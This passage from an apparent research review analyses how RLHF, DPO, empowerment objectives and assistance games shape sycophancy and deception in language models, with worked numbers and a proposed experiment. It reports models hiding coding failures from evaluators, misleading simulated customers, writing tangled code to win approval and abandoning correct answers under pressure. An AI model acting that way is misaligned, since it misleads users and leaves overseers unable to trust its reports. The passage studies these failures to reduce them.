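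All these methods still use human input. People write the principles, choose the judge and decide which models supply the replies. Users write many of the prompts, and the judge learned from human text and usually from human preferences. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) illustrates how much the judge's values could matter. In one step, a model rates from 1 to 5 how likely a judge that overweighted a particular value would be to make another model sycophantic.

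Some methods need no judge. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses a scoring rule called Bayesian Truth Serum. A model produces several answers to a question, each with a prediction of what the other answers will be. The rule gives higher rewards to answers that are more common than predicted, and it also rewards accurate predictions. The paper proves that in large groups of answers, a sycophantic answer has a lower expected reward than an honest one. In experiments, this training reduced sycophancy as much as rewarding the correct answer did. But the models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and rewarding the predictions alone worked nearly as well, which the paper leaves unexplained.

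### Dropping the separate reward model

DPO changes the formalism slightly and can use exactly the same comparisons as RLHF. It starts from the formula for RLHF's ideal policy, $\pi^{*}(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\exp(\hat r(x)/\lambda)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$\hat r(x) = \lambda \ln \frac{\pi^{*}(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + c,$$

where $c$ is the same for every reply to a prompt. Any policy therefore implies a reward, and a developer can fit the policy directly to the evaluators' choices by minimizing

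$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\sum_i \ln \sigma\!\left(\lambda \ln \frac{\pi(x_i^{+})}{\pi_0(x_i^{+})} - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(x_i^{-})}{\pi_0(x_i^{-})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the implied reward in place of a reward model, and $c$ cancels because the loss depends only on differences in reward. Training raises the probability of the preferred reply, relative to the starting model, and lowers that of the rejected one.

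With unlimited data, DPO and RLHF reach the same policy. If evaluators prefer the answer that muscle turns into fat in 62 percent of comparisons, DPO with $\lambda = 0.5$ raises the policy's rate of agreeing with that claim from 30 to about 54 percent, as RLHF did in the earlier example. DPO removes the separate reward model, but it still leaves the person outside the environment and gives the policy no incentive to ask what she wants.

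This is also why Lang and colleagues' theorem about hidden errors applies to DPO. They rely on an earlier result that inverse preference learning, a family of methods that includes DPO, converges to a policy that maximizes whatever implied reward best matches the evaluators' choices. Evaluators who see only a log choose by how good the work looks, so the implied return is $G_{\text{obs}}$, which RLHF also learns. In the CUDA example, with $r = 1$ and an evaluator who is 50 percent suspicious, a hidden failure looks worth −2 and a logged one −4. With $\beta = 1$, she prefers the hidden failure 88 percent of the time, so DPO makes hiding more likely even though no one trains a reward model.

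Measurements of sycophancy after DPO vary a lot. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 at each stage of training. The first two use DPO and SmolLM3 uses a variant of it. The table shows percentage scores before and after the preference stage.

| Test | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers under pressure | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 | 53.4 → 48.0 |
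| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 | 91.8 → 91.8 |
| Flattering users who ask for advice | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 | 76.6 → 74.2 |

The preference stage raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four, but the average change over all nine was only about 0.3 points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, which supports Yao and colleagues' finding that models learn to back down before they train on preference comparisons. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose by another 11.7 points when it later trained on verifiable rewards, where no one judges each reply.

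OLMo 3's increase under pressure may be smaller than the jump from 12 to 32 percent that Blank and colleagues found because the tests differ. Yang and colleagues' challenges escalated from a simple denial to arguments and citations, so they may have overturned most of the weakly held answers even before DPO, leaving less room for an increase.

Blank and colleagues' experiments help explain why DPO raises sycophancy in some models and not others. Training on Tülu 3's original preference data, in which GPT judged replies from a varied pool of models, slightly reduced how often the model backed down. When the researchers kept the prompts but took the preferred replies from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, the rate more than doubled. In OLMo 3, six other methods that learn from contrasts between replies raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. Imitating only the preferred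 replies produced less than half of the increase, so the training objective made a clear difference here.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more responsible for sycophancy than human preferences are. But models that had already gone through preference training generated much of the fine-tuning data, so human preferences may have had an indirect effect. Humans didn't judge the pairs in question for either OLMo 3 or Tülu 3, so these results don't show what DPO does with human feedback. The best evidence from a comparison that holds the feedback fixed is still Liang and colleagues' shop experiment, in which models trained with PPO and models trained with DPO both learned to mislead customers from the same simulated judge's feedback.

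### Longer conversations and empowerment

Training on the outcome of a conversation changes the formalism more than DPO does, because the policy also learns from the user's later replies. It usually changes the feedback too. Shani and colleagues' evaluators saw how each conversation ended, which a judge of single replies does not. Zhang and colleagues' labels for clarifying questions relied on known correct answers. Isolating the effect of longer conversations would require comparing single-reply and whole-conversation training with judgments based on the same information.

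Ellis and colleagues went further with their coding assistant, which doesn't infer preferences at all. Its objective is empowerment, which measures how much a person's next action affects what happens later. When a programmer is typing something predictable, her next word carries little information about where the program is going, so the assistant writes those parts for her.

In mathematical terms, let $w$ be the next piece of text the programmer writes, $f$ the text that follows later, and $h$ the program so far. Her empowerment is the mutual information between $w$ and $f$, which can't exceed the uncertainty about $w$:

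$$I(w; f \mid h) \le H(w \mid h).$$

Ellis and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with a language model, whose probabilities determine where the assistant stops. Suppose the model gives the next four words probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60. The running product after each word is 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.55. If the product has to stay above 0.80, the assistant learns to write three words and stop.

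In the study with 18 programmers, the assistant trained for empowerment made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the baseline. The programmers accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions and 6.2 percent of the baseline's. The baseline was the same Llama model without that training and with a limit on the length of its suggestions, so the study didn't compare empowerment with a new round of RLHF.

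The feedback also differs completely from RLHF's, because there were no human ratings, so the assistant had no approval to pursue. Its examples were 4,138 programs that another language model wrote and the researchers didn't check for correctness. Predictable text isn't always right, so an assistant trained this way might help a programmer finish a common mistake. The effect would resemble that of sycophancy, though approval would play no part in causing it.

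### AssistanceZero's recipe for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues propose changing both the formalism and the feedback for language models. The assistant talks to a simulated user whose task it can't see, and the conversation continues until the user ends it. The score comes from hidden tests or from a judge that has access to the task and is as capable as the assistant. Developers could also train the simulated user further on real conversations. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the assistant to ask more questions and to have less reason to deceive.

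These benefits come from different parts of the recipe. Suppose a program is worth 10 points if it has the right feature and no bug. The user's request is ambiguous, and the likelier reading is right 60 percent of the time. Asking her which she meant subtracts 1 point. There is also a 30 percent chance of a bug that she wouldn't notice, and checking for it subtracts another point. Her approval reflects whether the feature is the one she wanted and any points lost to asking or checking, but not whether there is a bug. The table gives the true value of what the best-scoring assistant does under each design.

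| | Scored on approval | Scored on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | Guesses, doesn't check: 4.2 | Guesses, checks: 5.0 |
| A conversation | Asks, doesn't check: 6.0 | Asks, checks: 8.0 |

The hidden tests make the assistant check for bugs whether or not it can talk to the user, and the conversation makes it ask questions whichever score it maximizes. Together, the two changes raise the value by 3.8, more than the sum of their separate gains (0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6), because checking for bugs is worth more when the program has the right feature.

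On this analysis, it is the hidden information that discourages deception, as it did in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, and ordinary reinforcement learning could use it too. Under either formalism, a model could still learn to exploit flaws in the judge or the tests.

The two formalisms also differ less here than they seem to. Once a developer fixes the simulated user, only the assistant is left to train, and the developer can try to train it directly with PPO, as researchers did in Minecraft. The assistance game adds a varying goal that is hidden from the assistant, a user who responds, and a reason for the assistant to plan for what it will learn from the user. AssistanceZero predicts the goal separately, which is one way to solve such a game, but nobody has yet shown that language models need this separate prediction.

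The hidden information isn't enough to produce a good assistant, either. The judges in Suh and colleagues' experiments always knew what the user wanted, but training clearly helped only when the simulated user was realistic.

### The missing comparison

No experiment has trained an assistance game on approval alone, and none has trained all four combinations in the table on the same tasks. The first experiment would be the best test of whether a better formalism can make up for bad feedback, because the assistant would get the same verdicts as in RLHF but treat them as evidence about the true reward.

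Suppose 40 percent of a model's programs are correct, whatever their style, and users approve every correct one. They also approve 60 percent of the wrong programs when the code is tangled and 20 percent when it is clear. Tangled code then wins approval 76 percent of the time and clear code 52 percent, so RLHF favors tangled code. An assistant with the right human model would work out how likely an approved program is to be correct:

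$$\text{tangled: } \frac{0.40}{0.76} \approx 0.53, \qquad \text{clear: } \frac{0.40}{0.52} \approx 0.77.$$

Multiplying by how often each style is approved gives 0.40 for both, so the assistant gains nothing by confusing the user. But this requires the human model to capture how style affects users' mistakes. If it assumes that users approve 40 percent of wrong programs regardless of style, every approval counts as 0.625, and the assistant again has an incentive to mislead because tangled code scores 0.48 and clear code 0.33.

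Coding would be a good setting for the full comparison, because a developer can easily give the user some tests and hide others. All four assistants should start from the same model and train on the same tasks for the same number of conversations. Two would maximize a fixed score, one based on approval and the other on hidden tests. The other two would have to infer a hidden goal from a simulated user, again with one assistant trained on each source of feedback.

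The human model needs its own data on how often users make mistakes, and this extra data would give the assistance games an unfair advantage. A fifth assistant should therefore be trained with ordinary RLHF, using a reward corrected by the same human model. If it did as well as the assistance game trained on approval, the correction would explain the improvement. Every assistant also needs single-reply and whole-conversation versions, or the effect of longer conversations would be mistaken for an effect of the formalism.

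Real people should then use all the assistants, and the researchers should measure how often people accept wrong programs, how often the assistant asks useful questions, and how often it backs down from a correct answer. Since models can be sycophantic before this training begins, the change from the starting model matters more than the final score. If utility varied between people as much as it did in Liang and colleagues' study, the researchers would need about 220 people per assistant to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 in utility between two assistants.
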